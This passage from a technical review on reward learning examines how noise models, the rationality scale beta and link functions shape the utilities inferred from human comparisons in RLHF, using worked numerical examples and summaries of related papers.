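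The same calculation helps a learner choose which items to compare when it has only one teacher. If the reward is a weight w multiplied by a feature, two items that differ by d in that feature have a gap of wd. The information about w is d²β²P(1 − P), which equals x²P(1 − P)/w² and is again largest at x ≈ 2.4. The learner finds out little about w from items that are too similar, because their features barely differ, or from items that are too different, because the teacher almost never errs. *Active Reward Modeling*, by Shen, Sun and Ton, reaches a similar conclusion for language models, finding that the informative comparisons are between responses with moderate differences in reward.

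### Is the noisy professor worth asking?

The recommendation example has three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Professor 1 answers at random and is no help. Freedman and colleagues argue that the system will sometimes learn more from the noisy Professor 2 than from the highly accurate Professor 3, because only Professor 2's mistakes reveal the size of the utility gap.

The principle is right, and Professor 3's choices provide almost no information about the size of the gap. Even if Professor 3 preferred Application papers to Benchmark papers 1,000 times in a row, the system could rule out only gaps smaller than about 0.12 at the 95% level.

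But Professor 2 is too noisy to be much use either. This professor prefers Application papers 50.75% of the time if their relevance is 8 and 50.25% of the time if it is 6. Even if the system used all 1,000 steps of a run to ask Professor 2 about this one pair, the standard error of the estimated utility gap would be 6.3 points, more than twice the gap itself. Even learning which type Professor 2 values more would take about 12,000 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability, whereas one answer from Professor 3 is enough. A professor with β = 0.8 would have made a much better example.

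The calculation so far treats relevance as continuous. In the experiments, utilities could take only certain values, which the paper doesn't list, and this can make the problem easier. Suppose the system already knew that Benchmark papers were worth 5 and that Application papers were worth either 8 or 4. One answer from Professor 3 would reveal which, since 8 is above 5 and 4 is below it. If the possible values were 8 and 6, Professor 3's answers would be useless, since both are above 5. Starting from even odds, the system would need about 60,000 answers from Professor 2, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the truth, compared with about 20 from a professor with β = 0.8.

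A grid can also let the system guess well from the order of the scores alone. If relevance scores were whole numbers from 1 to 10, there would be 120 combinations in which Application papers score above Benchmark papers and Benchmark papers score above Theory papers. ICLR is the better conference in 96 of these, ICML is better in 16, and they tie in the other eight. A system that assigned equal probability to all 120 would recommend ICLR, which would usually be right, but not if the scores were 6, 5 and 1.

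Freedman and colleagues tested several algorithms on 20 recommendation problems with different relevance scores and conferences, running each algorithm 25 times per problem. Their Active Teacher Selection (ATS) algorithm tracks a probability distribution over possible utilities and conference contents, and simulates future steps to decide whether to recommend a conference or question a particular professor. The simpler baselines explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS and the baselines all recommended the best conference about twice as often as an algorithm that picked conferences at random. ATS earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the relevance scores most accurately.

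A version of ATS that could decide when to ask a question, but not whom to ask, recommended all the conferences about equally often. Two of the three professors give almost worthless answers, so it makes sense that choosing among them helped. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a system can learn the size of a utility gap from a noisy teacher's mistakes. Even 1,000 answers from Professor 2 reveal little, so most of ATS's accuracy probably came from Professor 3's answers about order and from the restricted set of utilities.

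Their second application, a simulated vaccine trial, uses less extreme values. The teachers are three COVID-19 tests: a symptom survey with β = 0.36, an antigen test with β = 1.32 and a PCR test with β = 2.54. A patient with no symptoms has a utility of 8, one with a cough 3 and one with a fever 0.5. By the Fisher formula, one survey provides nearly 90 times as much information as one antigen test about the size of the gap of 7.5 between no symptoms and a fever. For the gap of 2.5 between a cough and a fever, the antigen test provides the most information, more than twice as much as the survey and five times as much as the PCR test. The best teacher therefore depends on the size of the gap the learner is trying to estimate.

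### When to ask a less rational teacher

A learner that doesn't yet know the gap has to choose a teacher based on its current beliefs. Peter Barnett, Rachel Freedman and two colleagues analyze this choice in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assuming that the learner knows every teacher's β and that all the teachers share the same reward function. Before each question, the learner calculates how accurate its beliefs would be, on average, after an answer from each teacher, and asks the teacher with the highest expected accuracy.

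The first case is a learner whose belief about a single gap is a bell curve. If the curve is centered on zero, the learner doesn't know which item is better, and the most rational teacher is the most informative. The same is true if the curve is very wide, because a reliable answer eliminates many possibilities. If the curve is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, the learner already knows which item is better, and a near-perfect teacher would only confirm it. For a range of such beliefs, the best teacher has a rationality β of about 1.

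This result also shows a problem with the common method of choosing questions that remove as much probability as possible from the learner's current beliefs. Barnett and his colleagues point out that a higher β always removes more probability, but doesn't necessarily leave the learner with more accurate beliefs.

They then simulated a system that learns to recommend restaurants. Each restaurant had cleanliness and spiciness scores between 1 and 10, and was either vegan-friendly or not. The reward was a weighted sum of these three features, with each weight between −10 and 10. The system could choose among 21 teachers whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. It asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, and they repeated the procedure 100 times with new weights.

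The experiments tested two measures of accuracy: the expected squared distance between the learner's weights and the true ones, and the log loss, which is lower when the learner assigns more probability to the true weights. Choosing teachers by either measure worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the teacher with β = 1, or asking a random teacher. The learner began by asking highly rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as it grew more certain, so in effect it learned the order of the utilities before the sizes of the gaps between them.

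In the restaurant example, choices made without error also reveal relative size. Suppose an error-free teacher would give up one point of cleanliness for anything more than two points of spiciness, but for nothing less. Cleanliness must then have twice the weight of spiciness. With enough varied restaurants, this teacher's choices would reveal all the ratios between the weights, but not their overall size. Two random restaurants in this simulation typically differ by about 30 utility points, so even a teacher with β = 0.2 would get such a pair wrong only once in about 400 comparisons. Most of the evidence about overall size therefore comes from close decisions or from the least rational teachers.

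*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* also proves that the learner's beliefs converge to the true weights if it asks enough random questions of teachers with positive, finite β. On average, each answer raises the probability of the true weights relative to a wrong set, unless both sets predict the same choice rate for that question. At β = 0, all weights predict a rate of 50%. As β grows without limit, any two sets of weights that rank a pair in the same order make the same prediction about it. For values in between, weights that predict different utility gaps also predict different choice rates, so evidence for the true weights accumulates. The proof requires the correct β for each teacher, because the likelihood ridge reappears when β is unknown.

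### When order is enough and when noise is not

When an agent takes a series of actions, the aim is usually to find the best policy, and a learner may be able to do that without recovering the true rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ask what kinds of comparison make this possible. A teacher compares segments of behavior of equal length. Most work on learning from such comparisons assumes the teacher judges a segment by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

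Partial return has been proven not to be identifiable in general if the teacher makes no mistakes. In one counterexample, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11, when its expected reward is 0.5, but not if the prize is 9, when its expected reward is −0.5. In both cases, an error-free teacher prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so the learner can't tell which action is better. The conference example has the same structure.

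A teacher makes fewer mistakes when the utility gap is larger, so the learner can tell which of two gaps is larger by checking which preference is more reliable, without knowing β. For example, a teacher with β = 0.1 prefers the safe outcome to losing 73.1% of the time. The same teacher prefers winning to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if the prize is 11, and 71.1% of the time if it is 9.

Knox and colleagues also identify problems that noise doesn't solve. One arises when routes to the end of a task differ in length. Suppose a robot can leave a room directly, in one step with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better because its total is −8. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the direct route better, with a total of −13 against −14 for the detour. Yet if the teacher compares single steps, the gap is 6 in both cases, so the subtraction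 leaves every choice probability unchanged, whatever the value of β. The same holds for longer segments if the two being compared are equal in length. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, this ambiguity made the partial-return model perform very badly until they added a workaround.

If segments are only one step long, as in the best-known applications of RLHF to language models, the comparison includes no later rewards. The teacher's choices therefore provide no information about the discount rate, with or without noise.

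Knox and colleagues propose instead that teachers judge a segment by its regret, the total expected return the agent gives up by taking suboptimal actions. In the gambling example with a prize of 11, gambling has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. An error-free teacher who judges by regret therefore prefers even a losing gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, but prefers the safe action even to a winning gamble when the prize is 9. The order of this teacher's preferences is enough to show which action is better.

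When a teacher's preferences are based on regret, a learner can provably identify the optimal actions in general, with or without mistakes. Optimal segments have a regret of exactly 0 and all others have a positive regret, so the segments at the top of the teacher's ranking contain exactly the optimal actions. The learner doesn't need to infer the size of each reward from errors because the teacher weighed the possible outcomes before answering.

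This is hard for the teacher, who has to recognize optimal behavior and ignore luck. Knox and colleagues accept that teachers with little expertise are less likely to recognize optimal behavior. But they found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in a simple delivery game, where participants compared short segments of a vehicle's route.

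## What changes if the noise has a different shape?

An error in β changes every inferred utility gap by the same factor, so the ratios between gaps stay correct. But a teacher's choices might not follow a logistic curve. The noise model's shape is its link function, the curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. Changing the link function stretches some inferred gaps more than others, which changes their ratios and can change which option has the higher expected utility.

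### Three link functions

A Boltzmann-rational teacher's link function is the logistic curve, which follows from Gumbel errors. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 that leads to normal errors instead. The curve is then

P = Φ(βΔ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Economists call this the probit model. Here β is one over the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

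Under both curves, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Real people also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the gap, such as pressing the wrong button. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this when they trained simulated robots and Atari players. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because human raters keep making some errors however large the difference in reward. If r is the share of random answers, the link function is

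P = r/2 + (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

With r = 0.1, the better item never wins more than 95% of the time.

A learner that doesn't account for random answers will underestimate large utility gaps. Suppose β = 1, 10% of answers are random, and two pairs have gaps of 3 and 6. The better item wins 90.7% of the time in the first pair and 94.8% in the second. A plain logistic curve turns these rates into gaps of 2.28 and 2.90, so the second gap looks only 27% larger than the first when it is actually twice as large.

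The adjustment also limits the damage from a single wrong click. Under the plain logistic curve, if someone picks the lower-rated option in a pair with an estimated utility gap of 6, that choice pulls the estimated gap down with almost the maximum possible force. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, the pull is more than 20 times weaker, because under that assumption the choice was probably a slip.

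*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, simulates teachers similarly. Its teachers make a Boltzmann choice and then flip the answer with a fixed probability. Flipping 5% of answers has the same effect as answering 10% at random, since half of the random answers match the original choice.

### The same choices under each curve

Take the three types of conference paper again, Application (A), Benchmark (B) and Theory (T), but with a new professor whose utilities are unknown. This professor prefers B to T 80% of the time and A to B 94% of the time. To find the gaps, the learner runs each link function backwards. For the curve with random answers, this means calculating

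βΔ = ln[(P − r/2) / (1 − r/2 − P)].

The student has to choose between a conference with only Benchmark papers and one with 30% Application papers and 70% Theory papers. The last column of the table gives the expected utility of a random paper from the mixed conference, on a scale where a Theory paper is worth 0 and a Benchmark paper is worth 1.

| Link function | βΔ for B over T | βΔ for A over B | Ratio of the A–B gap to the B–T gap | Mixed conference |
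|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.75 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 1.61 | 4.49 | 2.79 | 1.14 |

The Benchmark conference is better under the logistic and normal curves, but the mixed conference is better if 10% of the professor's answers are random. Unlike β, the share of random answers, r, does not cancel out of the ratio. The recommendation changes when r reaches about 7%, so a learner that assumed 5% would recommend the Benchmark conference and one that assumed 10% would recommend the mixed conference.

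The curves differ mainly for pairs in which one option is chosen much more often than the other. The next table gives the utility gap needed for each choice rate, as a multiple of the gap needed for a rate of 80%.

| Choice rate | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 94% | 1.98 | 1.85 | 2.79 |
| 99% | 3.31 | 2.76 | impossible |
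| 99.9% | 4.98 | 3.67 | impossible |

When the preferred option is chosen less than 80% of the time, all three curves are close to straight lines, so the choice of curve hardly affects the gap ratios. At 99.9%, the logistic gap is more than a third larger than the normal one. Gap ratios are therefore more reliable when they are estimated from closely matched pairs, with large gaps calculated by adding up small ones.

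### Testing the shape

Comparisons can show that a link function is wrong, although they can't reveal the scale of the utilities. The gap between A and T is the sum of the other two gaps, so each curve predicts how often the professor will prefer A to T, a pair the learner hasn't used yet. The prediction is 98.4% for the logistic curve, 99.2% for the normal curve, and 94.8% for the curve with 10% random answers. For the logistic curve, adding the gaps in this way is equivalent to Luce's Product Rule.

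In 1,000 comparisons of A with T, the professor should choose T about 16 times if the curve is logistic, 8 times if it is normal, and 52 times if 10% of the answers are random. A learner that starts with even odds between the logistic and normal curves needs an average of 1,100 to 1,400 of these comparisons to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true one. This assumes the learner has the exact rates of 80% and 94%. If it has to estimate each rate from the same number of comparisons, it needs a little over a third more comparisons of each pair. Distinguishing the plain logistic curve from the one with 10% random answers takes only about 110 to 170 comparisons of A with T.

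The test needs a closed loop of comparisons, because every curve fits perfectly if the professor compares only A with B and B with T. If the professor compares all pairs of n items, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 choice rates remain as checks after the learner has estimated the gaps. Three items provide one check, and ten provide 36.

A single check can rule out a fully specified curve, but not a family of curves with an adjustable parameter. If the professor preferred A to T 96.7% of the time, a learner could reject the logistic curve and the curve with 10% random answers, but a curve with 5% random answers would fit exactly. Some value of r fits any rate between 94% and 98.4%, so a learner that estimates r needs at least a fourth item to test the result.

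*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a general test. The user specifies a link function, and the test finds the best-fitting utilities and measures how far the predicted choice rates are from the observed ones. Makur and Singh define the departure from the model as, roughly, the root-mean-square difference between the true choice probabilities and the closest ones the link function allows. When teachers compare every pair of n items k times each, the smallest departure any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes four times as many comparisons of each pair.

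Fitted choice rates can be very close to the true rates even when the inferred utilities differ noticeably. If the professor's curve is normal and the learner fits a logistic curve to equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, each fitted rate is off by only about half a percentage point. A reward model can therefore predict held-out choice rates almost perfectly and still distort the ratios between utility gaps.

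A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Makur and Singh point out that these models leave out context effects, such as home advantage in sport, and assume that preferences are transitive. If a professor usually preferred A to B, B to T and T to A, her choices would fail the test whichever increasing curve was assumed. Pooled choices from teachers with different β values can also fail the logistic test, even if each teacher is Boltzmann-rational.

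### When the curve is unknown

Suppose the learner knows only that the curve rises with the gap. It can then infer from the professor's answers about the three types of paper that the A–B gap is larger than the B–T gap, because 94% is more than 80%. It can't tell how much larger, and the ratio of the two gaps could be 1.01 or 100. A conference with at least 50% Application papers and the rest Theory papers is better than the Benchmark conference under any such curve. If less than 50% are Application papers, which conference is better depends on the curve.

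More items can remove this uncertainty. If the professor prefers A to a fourth type of paper, M, 80% of the time and M to B 80% of the time, then the gaps between A and M, M and B, and B and T must all be equal, since they produce the same choice rate. The A–B gap is therefore twice the B–T gap, whatever the curve. The learner also now knows that doubling the 80% gap produces a rate of 94%, which gives it a point on the curve. The logistic curve predicts 94.1% for a doubled gap, the normal curve 95.4%, and the curve with 10% random answers 91.5%. With smaller steps, the learner could trace the rest of the curve in the same way.

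Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version of this result for language models. Suppose that two sets of utilities, U and U′, both explain all the choice rates, each with its own increasing curve. Pairs with equal rates have equal gaps under U and also under U′, so some increasing function m converts every gap under U into the corresponding gap under U′. For any three responses, the gap between the best and the worst is the sum of the two smaller gaps, which means that

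m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a positive constant, so U′ is a positive affine transformation of U. Pitis used a similar argument to derive the exponential form, but with odds that multiply rather than gaps that add.

The proof requires that, for every gap u that the utilities allow and every sufficiently small gap v, some prompt has three responses with gaps of u and v between them, and that the data cover all three pairs of those responses. If each prompt has only two possible responses, this requirement fails, and the learner can recover the gaps only up to an increasing transformation. Even when the requirement is met, the overall scale and each prompt's additive constant remain unknown.

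A learner with unlimited data can recover gap ratios without assuming a logistic curve, but when data are limited, the assumption saves it from estimating the curve. One of Kallus's methods estimates the curve and the utilities together. For each candidate policy, the learner finds the increasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable under the utilities that policy implies. It then keeps the policy with the best fit. Kallus warns that this can be hard to optimize, because the fit may change abruptly as the policy changes, and he also develops smoother alternatives. Response times may also provide information about the curve.

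### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

Most developers fit a Bradley–Terry model without testing or estimating the curve. The model produces utilities whether or not its logistic assumption is true. Pukdee and colleagues work out what those utilities are.

Their result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the true probability of a choice is p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

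D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the average log-likelihood the model loses per answer by predicting q instead of p. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the teacher on the pairs the developers collected.

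If a Bradley–Terry model can match every choice rate, these weights have no effect, because the same utilities make every divergence zero. Otherwise, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the weights determine the compromise. Suppose 10% of the professor's answers are random, so the true ratio of the A–B gap to the B–T gap is 2.79. The table shows the ratio a Bradley–Terry model recovers from unlimited data for each mix of comparisons.

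| Mix of comparisons | Recovered ratio of the A–B gap to the B–T gap |
|---|---|
| B with T ten times as often as each other pair | 1.71 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.92 |
| A with B ten times as often as each other pair | 2.25 |

The professor has the same preferences in all three rows. Two companies that hired the same teachers but sampled pairs differently would learn different utilities, and neither would get close to the true ratio. The model would also recommend the wrong conference in all three cases.

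A Bradley–Terry model can fit preference data perfectly even if the teacher isn't Boltzmann-rational. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly whenever, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. The fitted utility of a response is then, up to a constant, the log of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source.

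A developer might label every response from a strong language model as preferred and every response from a weak one as rejected. Suppose the strong model writes one response 4% of the time and the weak model writes it 1% of the time, while both write a second response 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry utility of the first response will be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. This implies that the first response is preferred to the second 80% of the time, which matches the labels exactly. But nobody compared the two responses, and the utility gap measures only which model tends to write them.

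### Can small errors in the model cause large errors in the utilities?

The logistic and normal curves can predict nearly the same choices and still imply different utility gaps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how much a wrong human model can distort the inferred reward. They study demonstrations, where the learner infers the reward from a person's actions, and measure the error in the human model by KL divergence. They assume the correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which sets aside the problem of scale.

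The negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, any dataset and any error size above zero, there is a possible true human model that differs from the assumed one by less than that amount in every situation. Yet if people follow that true model, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters. The result doesn't rely on unusual data, since every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

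In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown parameter θ, with low numbers better when θ is low. The learner sees a single choice. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that if θ is below 0.001, the probability density in a narrow window around that choice is a billion times higher. If the window is narrow enough, the learner's model and the true model are almost identical by KL divergence. But under the true model, the observed choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner doesn't know this.

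Hong and her colleagues regard such a person as contrived, because the bias has to occur at exactly the actions in the dataset. Their positive result excludes cases like this by requiring strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed models, so a better human model gives a smaller bound on the error.

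The guarantee depends heavily on the size of c. For a single comparison with a logistic curve and β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P). If the better item never wins more than 94% of the time, 2/c is about 35. If it can win up to 99.9% of the time, 2/c is about 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for lopsided pairs, which are also the pairs on which the logistic and normal curves disagree most.

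Random answers break the condition. Under the curve that Christiano and colleagues used, the log-probability of an upset falls more and more steeply as the gap grows, until the better item wins about 78% of the time. Beyond that point it falls less and less steeply, curving upwards. The inferred utilities may still be accurate, but this theorem no longer guarantees that.

Hong and colleagues then tested several realistic biases. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or gave too little weight to later rewards. Ten real people provided demonstrations in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and gave the learner a series of human models, ranging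 from a nearly optimal pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing pad's position.

A small error in the model did not cause a large error in the reward in any of these experiments. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the pad, and a neural reward model can go wrong in many more ways.

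### Training with the wrong curve

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, measured the effect of a wrong link function on trained behavior. They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 101 simulated teachers who compared trajectories by their returns. In one condition, the teachers' choices followed a logistic curve. In the other, they followed a linear one,

P = ½ + γΔ,

cut off at 0 and 1, where γ plays the role of β. (For the professor above, a linear curve would give a gap ratio of 1.47 and predict that A always beats T.) The methods that need a link function assumed a logistic curve in both conditions.

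ZPG and Sign-SZPO both make a small random change to the policy, run the old and new versions once each, and have the teachers vote on which run was better. They differ mainly in how they use the votes. ZPG inverts the logistic curve to convert the share of votes into an estimated difference in return, then adjusts the policy in proportion to that estimate. Sign-SZPO uses only the majority vote, so it doesn't require knowing the curve.

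Zhang and Ying compared these with three other methods. RM+PPO fits a reward model and trains the policy on it, as in standard RLHF. Online DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons and also assumes a logistic curve. Evolution strategies (ES) keeps whichever version of the policy the teachers prefer and assumes no particular curve. All five methods started from the same policy, which imitated an expert. The table gives the average final return over 50 random seeds.

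| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| ES | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| RM+PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With linear teachers, ZPG's return fell by 22% in HalfCheetah and 8% in Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moves the policy in the right direction, because any increasing curve that equals one half at zero gives the correct sign. The wrong curve distorts only the size of each step, much like a badly chosen learning rate. RM+PPO did so poorly in both conditions that its results are weak evidence about the effect of the curve.

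The linear teachers were also less sensitive to small differences in return, however, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape. In HalfCheetah, the slope of the curve at zero was 0.00075 for the logistic teachers and 0.0005 for the linear ones. For two runs whose returns differ by 100, a logistic teacher picks the better one 57.4% of the time and a linear teacher 55%. A majority vote of 101 teachers is then right about 93% of the time if they are logistic and 84% if they are linear. Some of ZPG's loss may therefore come from noisier answers. Even ES, which assumes no link function, lost 22% of its return in Hopper.

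The problem is larger in an additional experiment on a five-by-five grid, where RM+PPO and DPO did much worse with linear teachers. The slope at zero was 0.25 for the logistic curve and 0.02 for the linear one, so the logistic teachers were more than 12 times as sensitive to small differences in return. A cleaner experiment would give both curves the same slope at zero, so that the teachers were equally reliable on close comparisons and differed only when the returns were far apart.

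## When does it matter for RLHF that the scale is assumed?

Developers who train language models on human comparisons rarely estimate β. They set it to 1, usually without mentioning it, and treat all the comparisons as if one teacher had made them. If the true value is different, every learned utility gap is wrong by the same factor. Whether this matters depends on how the developers use the utilities.

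### Common practice

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with an approach that later work followed. Apart from the allowance for random answers, their formula makes the probability of choosing a clip proportional to the exponential of its total predicted reward, with no β. Before training the policy, they shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They thought this was particularly appropriate because comparisons don't determine the rewards' zero point.

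Work on language models still assumed a single teacher. Freedman and colleagues give as examples Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained helpful and harmless assistants. They add that almost all deployed systems still rely on this assumption.

The standard likelihood still omitted β in 2026. In their review, Liu and colleagues note that this likelihood implicitly gives all annotators the same preference mechanism. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, practitioners either impose a normalization or use the rewards only to compare and rank responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes the logistic curve with no scale parameter as the widely used choice. Its β controls how far training moves the policy from the starting model and does not represent a teacher's rationality.

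### What developers gain

Fixing β makes the reward model easier to fit. The loss for one comparison is ln(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Its second derivative is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the winner is preferred. This is always positive, so the loss is convex in the reward gap. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is also convex in the weights, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Deep networks don't have this guarantee, because their rewards are not linear in their weights.

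Estimating β and the gap together would make the loss non-convex. For the teacher who picks the apple over the banana 95.3% of the time, β = 0.5 with a gap of 6 and β = 10 with a gap of 0.3 both give the lowest possible average loss, 0.19. Halfway between them, at β = 5.25 and a gap of 3.15, the loss is 0.78, but a convex loss could be no higher than 0.19 there.

Developers who use one β for everyone also don't need to record who made each comparison or collect enough answers from each annotator to fit a separate β.

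*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the reward model until its predicted win rates match those in the data. The gap between two responses' rewards then predicts how often teachers will prefer one to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

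A developer who only wants to predict how often people will prefer a new model's responses doesn't need to know β, provided that similar teachers will judge the responses. But if the developer normalizes the rewards, the gaps between them no longer equal log-odds, and converting them back requires the scaling factor. If normalization reduces the standard deviation from 4 to 1, for example, a gap of 1 now corresponds to log-odds of 4, or a win rate of 98.2%.

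### Decisions that do not depend on β

Suppose the teachers' true β is 2 and the developer sets it to 1. With unlimited data, every learned utility gap is twice the true one. A developer who generates 16 responses and shows the user the one with the highest reward will pick the same response as with the true utilities. The optimal policy is also unchanged if training only maximizes expected reward.

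Skalse and Abate prove a precise version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function from a person's policy instead of from comparisons. They ask when a learner with a mistaken model of the person will still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. When the learner assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior with a particular β, the correct ranking is guaranteed if and only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with some positive β. That β can differ from the assumed one and can even depend on the reward function, so the theorem allows for people who are more careful when more is at stake overall.

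Much weaker conditions are enough if the learner only has to identify the best policies. The noise doesn't have to resemble the Boltzmann formula, as long as the person takes every action with positive probability and the best actions are the most likely ones in each situation. By contrast, a learner that assumes error-free behavior isn't robust to any misspecification by either standard.

Skalse and Abate also show that any continuous noise model from which a learner can infer anything, not just the Boltzmann model, must respond to the scale of the rewards. Suppose that multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changed a person's behavior. Halving all the rewards repeatedly would then bring them as close to zero as one liked without changing the behavior. If behavior varies continuously with the rewards, it must be the same as it would be with rewards of zero. The same holds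 for every reward function, so everyone would behave identically whatever they wanted, and a learner could infer nothing about their rewards from their behavior.

Assuming the wrong discount rate, or being wrong about how actions affect the environment, is more serious than assuming the wrong β. Except in trivial environments, either error may lead the learner to infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

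These proofs don't cover pairwise comparisons, but there too a wrong β only rescales the utilities. Subtracting the mean, as Christiano and colleagues did, is harmless if every option involves the same number of steps. Otherwise it can change which option is best. For example, if someone had subtracted 3 from the reward for each step, Knox and colleagues' robot would have taken the wrong route out of the room.

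### The KL penalty

RLHF usually doesn't maximize reward alone. Reward models make errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two, and the KL coefficient λ is its price in units of reward.

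To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the solution Liu and colleagues give. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes only Z, so the undetermined constants don't affect the policy. The scale of the rewards does, because it changes r(y)/λ.

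Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, their true utilities differ by 1, and λ = 0.5. If the rewards equal the true utilities, the odds of the better response are exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained policy gives it 88.1% of the time. The table shows what happens when the developer assumes β is 1 but the teacher's true β is different.

| Teacher's true β | Learned gap | Better response at λ = 0.5 | λ that would restore 88.1% |
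|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.97% | 2 |

All four teachers have the same values, but the more consistent ones produce more one-sided policies. At λ = 1, the trained policy would choose between these two responses with exactly the teacher's odds, and halving λ squares those odds. The policy also moves further from the starting model when the teacher is more consistent, with a KL divergence of 0.33 at β = 1 and 0.60 at β = 2.

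The policy depends on the teacher's β and on λ only through the ratio β/λ, so changing λ can cancel the error completely. The developer can do this without knowing β, by training policies with several values of λ, checking how far each has moved and how good its responses are, and keeping the best. But the error matters if the developer copies λ from another project whose annotators had a different level of consistency.

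Normalizing the rewards also removes β. With utilities of 8, 7 and 2 for the apple, pear and banana, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40. A learner that found 4, 3.5 and 1 will get the same numbers. But the unit now depends on which items the developer includes. Without the banana, the apple and pear normalize to 1 and −1, so the gap between them grows from 0.38 to 2. If the developer keeps renormalizing as a policy learns to avoid bad responses, small differences between the remaining good ones will matter increasingly relative to a fixed KL penalty.

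### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the equation for r(y) above to replace rewards with probabilities. For a winner w and a loser l, let

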